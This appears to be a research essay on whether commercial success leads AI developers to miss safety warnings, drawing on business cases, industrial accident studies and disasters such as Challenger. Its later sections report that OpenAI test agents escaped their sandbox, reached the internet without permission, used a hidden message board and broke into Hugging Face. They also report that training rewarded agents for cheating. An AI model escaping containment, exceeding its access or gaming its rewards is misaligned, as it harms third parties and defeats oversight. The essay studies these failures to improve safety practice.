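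Similarly, an AI developer that took a warning seriously might double its safety team but leave its launch procedure unchanged. Commercial success would make it easier to expand the team, but not to change the procedure. If the later finding about control also applies, a warning would shift spending least at developers whose leaders think rivals will release an equally dangerous model whatever they do, and at those whose leaders think they already have the danger under control.

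Gilbert's remedy was to put the new business in a separate unit, where people could treat it as an opportunity. That works poorly for safety, because a safety team can't make a model safe unless the people who build and release it change what they do. A newspaper's website, by contrast, can succeed even if the print newsroom doesn't change.

### How much the cases prove

Many researchers chose their cases because the firms had failed. In *Organizational crisis* (2005), Probst and Raisch started with 100 of the largest corporate bankruptcies and crashes in Europe and the United States, and kept the 57 that had been successful until then. They attributed 40 of the failures to "burnout", a combination of traits such as excessive growth and an autocratic leader. These 40 had grown by nearly 30% a year for five years.

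The study had no comparison group of firms that survived, so it is weak evidence that fast growth is dangerous. Suppose 400 firms grew this fast and 40 failed, while 600 grew slowly and 60 failed. The failure rate would be 10% in both groups, and the 40 burnouts would look the same. Probst and Raisch attributed 12 more failures to "premature aging", in which the same traits were too weak, so their explanation covers both too much growth and too little and will fit most failures.

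The disk drive industry shows why the failure rate of established firms should be compared with that of newcomers. Of the 17 companies in the industry in 1976, 16 (94%) had failed or sold out to another company by 1995. But another 129 companies entered during that period, and 109 of them (84%) failed, even though they had less time to do so. Customers may well have misled the established firms, but most companies in this industry failed whether or not they had long-standing customers.

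Newcomers can also win because there are more of them. If five incumbents and 95 newcomers each try one business idea, and every idea is equally promising, a newcomer will have the best one 95% of the time. King and Baatartogtokh thought this numerical advantage played a part in at least 30% of the cases they examined.

Those 77 cases came from two books, the second written with Michael Raynor, in which Christensen developed the disk-drive study into the theory of disruptive innovation. King and Baatartogtokh asked at least one expert on each case whether it had four elements of the theory. They mostly avoided mentioning the theory until the end of the interview. When experts disagreed, the researchers counted the answer that favoured the theory.

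| Element of the theory | Cases that had it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The products improved beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents could have responded to the newcomers | 47 (61%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

If the four elements were unrelated, four or five cases would have had all of them by chance. Seven did, which is not many more, and this is a problem for a theory that treats the elements as parts of one process. But the element with the least support, products that are better than customers need, matters least for AI safety, because customers could steer a developer away from safety work even if they wanted every improvement they could get.

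In 2006, Christensen replied to earlier statistical criticism by arguing that the measures were too blunt and that closer study of individual cases supported him. King and Baatartogtokh conducted their survey partly in response. A defender of the theory could say that the survey's yes-or-no questions are also blunt. King and Baatartogtokh recommended keeping the theory as a warning about short-sighted managers, but doubted that it could predict what most firms would do.

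The theory has also produced false alarms. In 1995 Bower and Christensen warned that disk-drive makers were ignoring the even smaller 1.8-inch drives, just as they had ignored earlier formats. When a marketing executive at Conner disagreed, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". He turned out to be right, and companies no longer make 1.8-inch drives. A firm that had invested in every new format its critics recommended would have wasted a lot of money. Safety warnings are different, because the harm one might prevent is often far greater than the effort of looking into it.

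Even the usual example of a company that ignored a warning, Kodak, is open to dispute. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, points out that standard accounts blame inertia for Kodak's failure to move from film to digital photography. But according to King and Baatartogtokh, its rival Fujifilm survived mainly by applying its knowledge of chemicals and information technology to products such as coatings and cosmetics, and Fujifilm's few remaining cameras barely covered their operating costs. Kodak might have lost most of its business even if it had heeded every warning about digital cameras.

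### Missed markets and missed dangers

AI developers have some advantages over these companies. They are young, so their staff have had less time to form fixed beliefs. They also drive the technological change, so they can test their own models before anyone outside has them, whereas Nokia had to find out what Apple was building. And they publish warnings about their products. Anthropic has told investors that AI could be catastrophic, while Nokia's executives played down the iPhone in public even though it alarmed them in private.

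AI developers' public warnings about AI may help them less than they seem to. Nokia's leaders already believed in the general threat to their company but lacked accurate information about their own unfinished software. Similarly, the leaders of an AI developer could sincerely fear AI and still receive overly optimistic reports about how well a particular model's safeguards work.

Disk-drive customers steered established firms away from the new technology, whereas AI customers want more capable models. A model that is better at repairing software is usually better at breaking into it, so customers are paying for the change that makes the models more dangerous. Few have a reason to pay for measuring the danger to other people.

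The biggest difference is who suffers from the mistake. Missing a market shift hurts the firm, whereas the harm from a missed danger may fall mainly on others. When a firm misses a market shift, falling sales eventually force its managers to reconsider. Nokia replaced its chief executive in 2010, and *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) describes how it then changed radically from phones to networks. OpenAI's sales kept growing quickly despite the Hugging Face incident, so they gave managers no reason to look for a problem. A developer could keep making this kind of mistake for years and remain commercially successful.

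Nokia's managers wanted to know about the iPhone because their jobs depended on it, yet many of them still had a false picture of the company's position. A developer that was harmed less by its mistakes would presumably try less hard to find them. But an AI developer can nearly always respond by delaying a model or limiting who may use it, whereas experts thought incumbents had no workable response in 39% of King and Baatartogtokh's cases. A delay or limit might achieve little if a rival released a similar model the next week.

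Of the three main mechanisms, Christensen and Bower's applies best to AI developers, at least for dangers to people who aren't customers. It only requires a company to give its money and people to whatever its customers want, even if its staff are unafraid and its leaders well informed. It is also the mechanism most closely tied to commercial success, because a firm needs large customers before it can follow them. It would be evidence against this mechanism if a developer expanded its work on dangers to non-customers as fast as its sales grew, without pressure from customers or the law.

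What happened at Polaroid can also happen at an AI developer if the outdated belief is about safety instead of profit. Being young protects AI developers only a little, because their products change so quickly that a belief can be out of date within a year or two. Gilbert's finding about routines is also relevant, since a rich developer can easily enlarge its safety budget without changing its routines, but the evidence for that finding is mixed.

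The relevance of Nokia's mechanism varies the most between AI developers. AI researchers can find other jobs more easily than Nokia's managers could, and many leaders of AI companies understand the technology. But valuable shares can make a job hard to leave, and a chief executive who understands AI may still read only a summary of a test. An investigator could check for this failure by comparing the original safety report with the version that reached the people who approved the launch.

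## Profit, near misses and accidents in dangerous industries

Polaroid's and Nokia's mistakes mostly harmed the companies themselves, but mistakes by airlines and mining companies can hurt other people. Governments have counted accidents in these industries for decades, so researchers can check whether successful firms are safer.

Success can mean making money or going a long time without a disaster. An airline may lose money for ten years without a crash, or crash in its most profitable year. Premise 4, that people inside a firm take the absence of disaster as a sign of safety, is about the second kind of success. Making money could instead make a firm safer, because it pays for maintenance and training.

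### Profit and airline accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident couldn't lower the profit figure she was comparing it with. In simplified form, her model was

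expected accidents = flights × exp(b·m + other factors)

where m is the margin and b shows how strongly it matters. The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience and the year. Rose's main estimate of b was −0.97, so an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 7% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

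This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.54. It could also reflect differences in management, since good managers may improve both profit and safety. But when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the estimated link became stronger and more precise. Airlines tended to have more accidents after their less profitable years, which lasting differences in management can't explain.

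The link between profit and accidents was strongest among small airlines. At the largest airlines, profit had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that this is because large airlines can raise money more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, controls them more tightly. More profitable large airlines also reported more incidents, meaning hazards that stopped short of an accident, but this may be because careful airlines report more of them. Like large airlines, frontier AI developers have good access to money, but no regulator inspects them as the FAA inspects airlines.

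Growth may affect safety independently of profit. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) found that accidents per departure had increased since deregulation in 1978, and raised the concern that the industry's growth was outweighing improvements in safety. Rose's data, which end in 1986, show no such increase.

### Money to spend and orders to fill

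Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government records of worker injuries at 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the following year. They found no such link for cash flow once they compared each workplace with itself over time.

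Debt and injuries could have a common cause, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had.

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit markets seized up, and companies whose debts happened to fall due had to find the money elsewhere.
- Over the whole period, rising oil prices gave oil companies more cash for their other businesses, such as factories that had nothing to do with oil.

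One study compared workplaces affected by three events with similar unaffected ones. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce a company's injury rate by 8–12%. The test based on the oil event is weak because it covered only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies. But the three events affected almost unrelated groups of companies, and the results broadly agreed.

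These events changed how much companies could spend but not the value of their products. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied what happens when the product becomes more valuable. They compared safety at American metal mines from 1983 to 2015 with world metal prices, which no single mine can influence. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 1%, its injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, and inspectors found 0.13% more violations of safety and health rules. But when the price rose for a metal produced at another mine with the same owner, the first mine's injury rate fell.

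Their model explains the difference by splitting the effect of a price, p, on accidents, A, into three parts:

dA/dp = A_q·(dq/dp) + A_T·(dT/dq)·(dq/dp) + A_E·(dE/dp)

Here q is output, T is safety training and E is safety equipment. A_q is the number of extra accidents caused by a little more output. A_T and A_E are the corresponding changes in accidents for a little more training and equipment, and both are negative.

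1. A higher price makes the mine produce more, which causes more accidents.
2. Workers who are producing more spend less time on training, which also causes more accidents.
3. The mine can afford better equipment, which prevents some accidents.

Extra cash from another mine affects only the equipment, because it doesn't raise the value of an hour of production at the first mine. When the price of a mine's own output rose, the two harmful effects outweighed the helpful one.

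AI developers in 2026 have money from both investors and rising demand. Like cash from another mine, the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised from investors can pay for safety staff and computing without making delay more expensive. Rising demand does make delay more expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so a delay that lost the same share of a week's sales would cost about 12 times as much.

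The evidence from mines may understate the problem for AI, because employers seem to bear some of the cost of injuries to their workers. Workers can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was about 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. An AI developer may bear much less of the cost when its model harms a stranger.

### Banks that grew fast

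In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018) examined American banks from 1973 to 2014. They sorted the banks by how fast their lending had grown over three years, then followed them for another three. In the 2016 version, which covered 664 banks, shares of the fastest-growing quarter of banks did worse than those of the slowest-growing quarter by more than 12 percentage points in total.

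Banks set aside money for loans they expect to go bad, so their accounts also show how risky they thought their loans were. At the end of the growth period, the fast growers were more profitable than the slow growers and were setting aside less, but three years later both differences had reversed. If the fast growers had known that their new loans were riskier, and had accounted for them properly, they would have set aside more from the start.

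Recessions and mergers don't explain the result. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that many banks grew fast at some times and slowly at others, so a permanently reckless kind of bank doesn't explain it either. Stock analysts were also too optimistic about the fast growers, which is a reason to doubt that investors would warn a fast-growing AI developer about its risks.

The banks may not all have made an honest mistake. Fahlenbrach and colleagues say that executives might have rewarded loan officers for growth, who then took risks the executives couldn't see. Or the executives might have known about the risks and hidden them, in which case the banks knowingly accepted the danger.

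This study comes closest of all these to the claim about AI developers because it links fast growth with underestimating risk. A developer that sells agents to thousands of new businesses gets the revenue immediately, while some of the harm may appear much later. But banks eventually find out that they underestimated risk, because they lose money when their loans go bad. AI developers also publish nothing like a bank's loan loss figures. If they had to record before each launch how many serious incidents they expected, outsiders could later check whether fast growth had made them too optimistic.

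### Firms near their targets and far from them

Managers often judge profit against an aspiration level, so the distance from that target may matter more than profit itself. In *Perils and profits*, Madsen (2013) studied 133 American airlines that had 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. According to his university, BYU, the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was close to its profit target, and fell by 7% for every 10% that its results differed from the target in either direction. Madsen suggested that people take risks to achieve a goal without realising it.

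Charles and colleagues report that Caskey and Ozel (2017) similarly found higher injury rates at companies that only just met investors' earnings expectations than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

Two other studies found more misconduct among firms whose performance was far from their target. *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance* (Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues) compared British manufacturers convicted of breaking safety or environmental rules with similar firms that had no convictions. *Why "good" firms do bad things* (Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, 2010) looked for fraud, false claims, environmental violations and anticompetitive behaviour among large American manufacturers.

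| Study | Outcome | Well below target | Close to target | Well above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen | Airline accidents | Lower risk | Highest risk | Lower risk |
| Caskey and Ozel | Workplace injuries | Lower | Highest just above target | Lower |
| Wiengarten and colleagues | Safety and environmental convictions | Higher risk | Lowest risk | Higher risk |
| Mishina and colleagues | Lawbreaking | Depends on how prominent the firm is | Not compared separately | Higher risk |

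The studies may disagree because they measured different things. An accident usually leaves a record whether or not anyone is to blame, but a conviction depends partly on prosecutors. In 2017–18, British employers reported 70,062 accidents and courts convicted 493 firms, according to Wiengarten and colleagues. Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of ‘What Have You Done For Me Lately?’* reports that prominent firms committed 382 of the 469 offences that Mishina and colleagues found. Publicity may have affected these American figures, because newspapers and prosecutors watch prominent firms more closely.

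In *Sustaining Success* (2016), Mishina and colleagues give three reasons why success might lead firms to break the law. Managers get used to high results and fear losing them, feel they are gambling with someone else's money, or come to believe they can't fail. Wiengarten and colleagues found that spare capacity and stock generally didn't prevent breaches, especially at firms that were doing well. This finding fits overconfidence better than desperation. But a manager who knowingly breaks the law has accepted a risk, so these findings are only indirect evidence about missed warnings.

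OpenAI's run rate in November 2026 was about 20% below its own expectations. Madsen's result would suggest less danger than if OpenAI had nearly met them, while Wiengarten's would suggest more. Nobody yet knows which result applies to AI developers. The evidence on growth and demand is more consistent, and it suggests that an AI boom is riskier than developers' finances would imply.

### Warnings that build up before a disaster

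The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that disasters usually have an incubation period. During this period, people overlook or misunderstand a growing number of events that conflict with their beliefs about a danger. The period ends when something happens that nobody can explain away.

One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board, which owned the heap, about the danger of tipping waste behind the school. Turner found that organisations often dismissed outsiders' complaints because they assumed they understood the danger better than the outsiders did. The Coal Board was state-owned and in a shrinking industry, so an organisation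 does not have to be commercially successful to dismiss warnings in this way.

Turner's idea is hard to apply until a disaster has happened, because every large company has unexplained faults and unanswered letters, and most of them do not lead to disaster.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people who see a fault repeatedly can stop treating it as a warning. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings, which hot gas was not supposed to reach.

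1. After a flight, engineers found that gas had damaged a seal.
2. They studied the damage and concluded that the seal still had a safe margin.
3. The shuttle flew again and came back.
4. The damage became something they expected. They compared the next case with damage they had already accepted, although the original design allowed none.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because cold weather might stop the boosters' seals from working. According to Barkett and colleagues, delays to the launch schedule had gradually shifted the burden on engineers from showing that a flight was safe to showing that it was unsafe. *Challenger* launched anyway and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

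The night before the Challenger launch, the people debating whether to go ahead looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the undamaged flights, and this comparison revealed a link between cold and seal damage. Of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, only four had shown damage, while every colder launch had.

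Vaughan also saw structural secrecy in the launch decision, because the senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it. Another case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which began when a relief valve stuck open. The same thing had happened in 1977 at a plant in Ohio, where operators had also wrongly cut back the cooling water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors asked for clearer instructions in early 1978, but his warning hadn't reached Three Mile Island's operators by the time of the accident.

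### How people judge a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm and, by luck, did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge such events in experiments they published in 2008. In one, students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft because of time pressure. There were three versions of the ending:

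- The mission succeeded without trouble.
- A design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be facing the sun in a way that saved the mission.
- The same flaw caused the same problem, and the spacecraft was lost because it was facing the wrong way.

Although the manager had made the same decisions each time, participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss. Near misses can therefore fail as warnings because people misinterpret them, even when everyone knows exactly what happened.

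In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm was likely. Those who knew that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Some of this extra willingness may have been reasonable, since a safe drive is weak evidence that driving is safe. But Dillon and Tinsley argued that people took more risk because near misses made the danger feel smaller.

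In later work, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss emphasised how nearly the harm had happened. If an AI agent tried to break into another company's server and failed only because the password had changed that morning, writing "no damage occurred" in the incident report could reassure readers, while writing "the old password would have worked" might alarm them.

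These experiments support the part of premise 4 about clean records. None of them varied how much money a company was making, so they don't show that commercial success makes the mistake worse.

### What thirty quiet releases prove

Suppose each release has the same chance, p, of causing a disaster, and the releases are independent. The chance of n releases in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a quiet record still allows at the usual 95% level:

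(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 quiet releases, the upper limit is about 3/30, or one in ten. If one release in ten caused a disaster, a developer would still have a 4% chance of 30 quiet releases in a row. The developer would need about 3,000 quiet releases to show that the rate was below one in a thousand. At one release a month, that would take 250 years.

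The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the *Challenger* accident, a record consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in eight. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. There had been too few flights to tell who was right. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' figure.

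The limit doesn't apply if each release is a more capable system than the last. Thirty chatbot releases without an incident provide almost no evidence about the safety of the first agent that can break into a well-defended network.

The calculation works better for repeated use of a single model. If people use a model a billion times without a disaster, the upper limit is three disasters per billion uses. But if use then grows to ten billion a year, the same limit would allow up to 30 disasters a year. Commercial success therefore gives a product more chances to fail. The limit also assumes that future users will resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who are looking for a weakness.

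### Weaker oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX

A clean record can also reassure the outsiders responsible for checking a company's work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave it faulty data. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, steep angles of flight. During development, Boeing made it more powerful and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

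Boeing employees acting as FAA representatives did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues write that decades of mostly successful work together had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking independently. When some FAA engineers objected to how the agency was certifying the plane, their managers overruled them, according to a congressional investigation.

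Customers influenced the design too. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required it. This gave Boeing a reason to present the MAX as a small change to an old aircraft.

Boeing was commercially successful by most measures, and its revenue passed $100 billion for the first time in 2018. But it had chosen to modify the old 737 because Airbus was selling a more efficient rival, the A320neo, and designing a new plane would have taken longer. Boeing was therefore both successful and under competitive pressure, and this case alone can't separate the effects of the two.

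The failure between the crashes looks more like accepting a risk than missing one. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

### The same mechanisms at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from these disasters are already at work in AI development.

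| Mechanism | Past example | Their account of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping launch schedule | Companies and countries are racing, so people who urge caution have to prove their case |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttle flights that returned with damaged seals | Developers treat good test scores and quiet releases as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island | Safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives |
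| Erosion of independent oversight | The FAA and Boeing | Developers write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

They also think AI developers are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing were. Each historical case mainly illustrated one or two of the four mechanisms, but AI developers face all of them. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the leading AI companies are young and their systems are harder to understand. Expertise in testing frontier models also develops mainly inside the companies that make them, so outsiders may fall further behind each year.

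A developer could follow all its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster, because the procedures themselves may lead it to accept more risk. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA engineers documented damage to the space shuttle's booster seals, and managers formally reviewed it before each launch.

The FAA had real power over Boeing and gave some of it up. AI companies have never had a regulator of that kind, so "erosion" doesn't describe AI oversight very well. An AI regulator would have to gain access and expertise that the FAA already had.

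The choice of cases limits the argument more seriously. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If the mechanisms are that common, most organisations with them presumably avoid catastrophe, so finding them at an AI developer reveals little about how likely a disaster is.

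Barkett and colleagues admit other limits to their comparison. Engineers could inspect and measure a damaged O-ring, but it's often unclear whether an AI model's strange behaviour is a warning or normal. AI developers also employ large safety teams and know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues believe this knowledge won't help much if the organisations stay the same, but they concede that this is hard to verify.

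The Hugging Face incident has been described as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. But to show normalisation of deviance, an investigator would need evidence that OpenAI's staff had seen smaller escapes before and come to accept them.

Barkett and colleagues say they have no "smoking gun". When safety researchers resign or a company rewrites its safety policy, the company may be drifting, or it may be learning under difficult conditions. They propose checking whether companies change their policies after new safety findings or after rivals' moves.

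## Is commercial success the reason AI developers missed warnings?

OpenAI's staff had seen smaller escapes before the Hugging Face incident, and the company has published the dates. This makes the incident the best available test of premise 5, that AI developers missed warnings because of success, structure and clean records rather than for other reasons.

### Four warnings in eight weeks

In the second week of July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table lists the warnings OpenAI had. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

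| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July response | Escalating |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff let the test continue | Probably interpreting |
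| 5 July | An internal service that had failed because of heavy activity by agents | The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and testing resumed | Interpreting, because the May findings were missing |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day | None, but the harm had already happened |

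The June decision is the hardest to classify. Someone did make a decision, but it counts as accepting a risk only if they judged that risk roughly correctly, and OpenAI wrote that its staff had still not understood the wider implications of the message board on 5 July. The on-call staff's thinking is not public, and the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Outside reviewers couldn't supply it because OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

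On 5 July the security team was dealing with a broken service, which it knew how to repair. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the message board, which was a sign of the larger problem. The agents had a new board within three days.

Hugging Face had already announced the attack when an alert finally led OpenAI to discover it. The alert concerned credentials for a service that OpenAI ran for its own use, so the company found the harm to Hugging Face by investigating a threat to its own systems. We would expect this from Premise 1.

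OpenAI also failed to notice things it could have seen. It already used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI has improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

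OpenAI's customer products had better protection than its tests. In a follow-up evaluation, the company found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Testers remove safeguards on purpose to learn what a model can do, so the missing safeguards alone do not show that the company protects only what earns money. But learning what a model can do is a poor reason to leave out monitors, which could have raised an alarm without making the test easier or harder.

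### The employees and researchers who raised concerns

Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to say OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carried the Times report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

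The employees had warned that monitoring was missing, and the executives responded by talking about releases. The missing monitoring later let the agents work unseen. This exchange is the best evidence for the claim that commercial success led developers to miss warnings. The warning reached people with authority, so they either failed to act on it or knowingly accepted the risk.

The answer doesn't show why the release date mattered so much. It may have mattered because a rival was about to launch something, or because delay costs a successful company more, as it did the American mines where injuries rose with metal prices. OpenAI took in about $770 million a week in the third quarter, so its leaders could have hurried without being complacent.

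Although a release date may have hurried the testing programme as a whole, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Outside researchers met resistance too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the same New York Times report, describes two cases.

- In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI first questioned its methods, and the head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote a scornful message about the lengths the researchers had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.
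- In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. The report sat in the official reporting programme until one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

OpenAI nearly misinterpreted Hacktron's warning, because its staff seem to have taken it as an attack on the company, and it nearly failed to escalate Objective-See's. Neither case required OpenAI to delay a model, so pressure to meet release dates is a weak explanation for these near-failures. An overloaded or defensive security team would be a better one, and the team might have been less overloaded if the company had grown more slowly.

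Other complaints are older than OpenAI's commercial success. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They worried that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain the company's secrets. Some left meetings with leaders and the board believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

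If leaders neglected these warnings before the company had its most profitable product, commercial success can't have been the original cause, though it may have prolonged the neglect. But the warnings were about protecting secrets, which is a different problem from controlling agents during a test. The people who remember the warnings also know what happened later, which may affect their recollection.

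### OpenAI's account

OpenAI denies that it ignores people who raise concerns. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said it takes every report seriously, has internal channels for safety concerns and acts immediately on flaws that researchers report. He also said the company needed to move faster and had slowed some of its AI development, according to 凤凰网. Another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security.

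OpenAI was more critical of its own conduct when it wrote about the break-in itself. It called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred". Its August post says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but the technical report it published the same day uses the weaker "could have".

The company said the technical causes were that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that the agents kept going on tasks they couldn't solve. It said the organisational cause was weakness in how it escalated and responded to early signs. It has since been writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. That fits the May and June failures well.

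OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, stressed how fast the technology was moving and suggested in July that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything the models could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This fairly explains why nobody foresaw the particular way the agents escaped. It fits the May findings less well, because a team had already seen agents reach the internet, and telling the security leaders required no new science.

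The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in late July to streamline the company before selling shares to the public. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team, and the dispute remains unresolved. If the Financial Times was right, the decision would be a rare direct link between investors and weaker safety work.

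### Developers that slowed down while they grew

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, it took several steps that cost it time.

- In early August it slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) thought this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over such fears.
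- By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
- On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards, as explained in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
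- In late September it stopped training its most advanced models, after its newest one got past new safeguards and reached the internet. Days later it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

The new monitoring also added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

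A growing company can therefore act on a warning at great expense. But most of these steps followed a public embarrassment, and OpenAI was also growing before July, when similar information led to much less action. Because the company was growing in both periods, growth can't explain the change. At most, it could have raised the amount of evidence leaders needed before acting.

Fear of losing staff may also have mattered. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Resource dependence would predict that a developer listens to people it can't easily replace.

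The claim fits Anthropic less well, because the company took some costly steps before any public incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these steps.

In February, staff noticed that a model in training was learning to cheat on its tasks. The company threw away three days of training and changed the tasks. By spring, it was creating training environments (the simulated tasks and tools a model practises with) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. That month it also began a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

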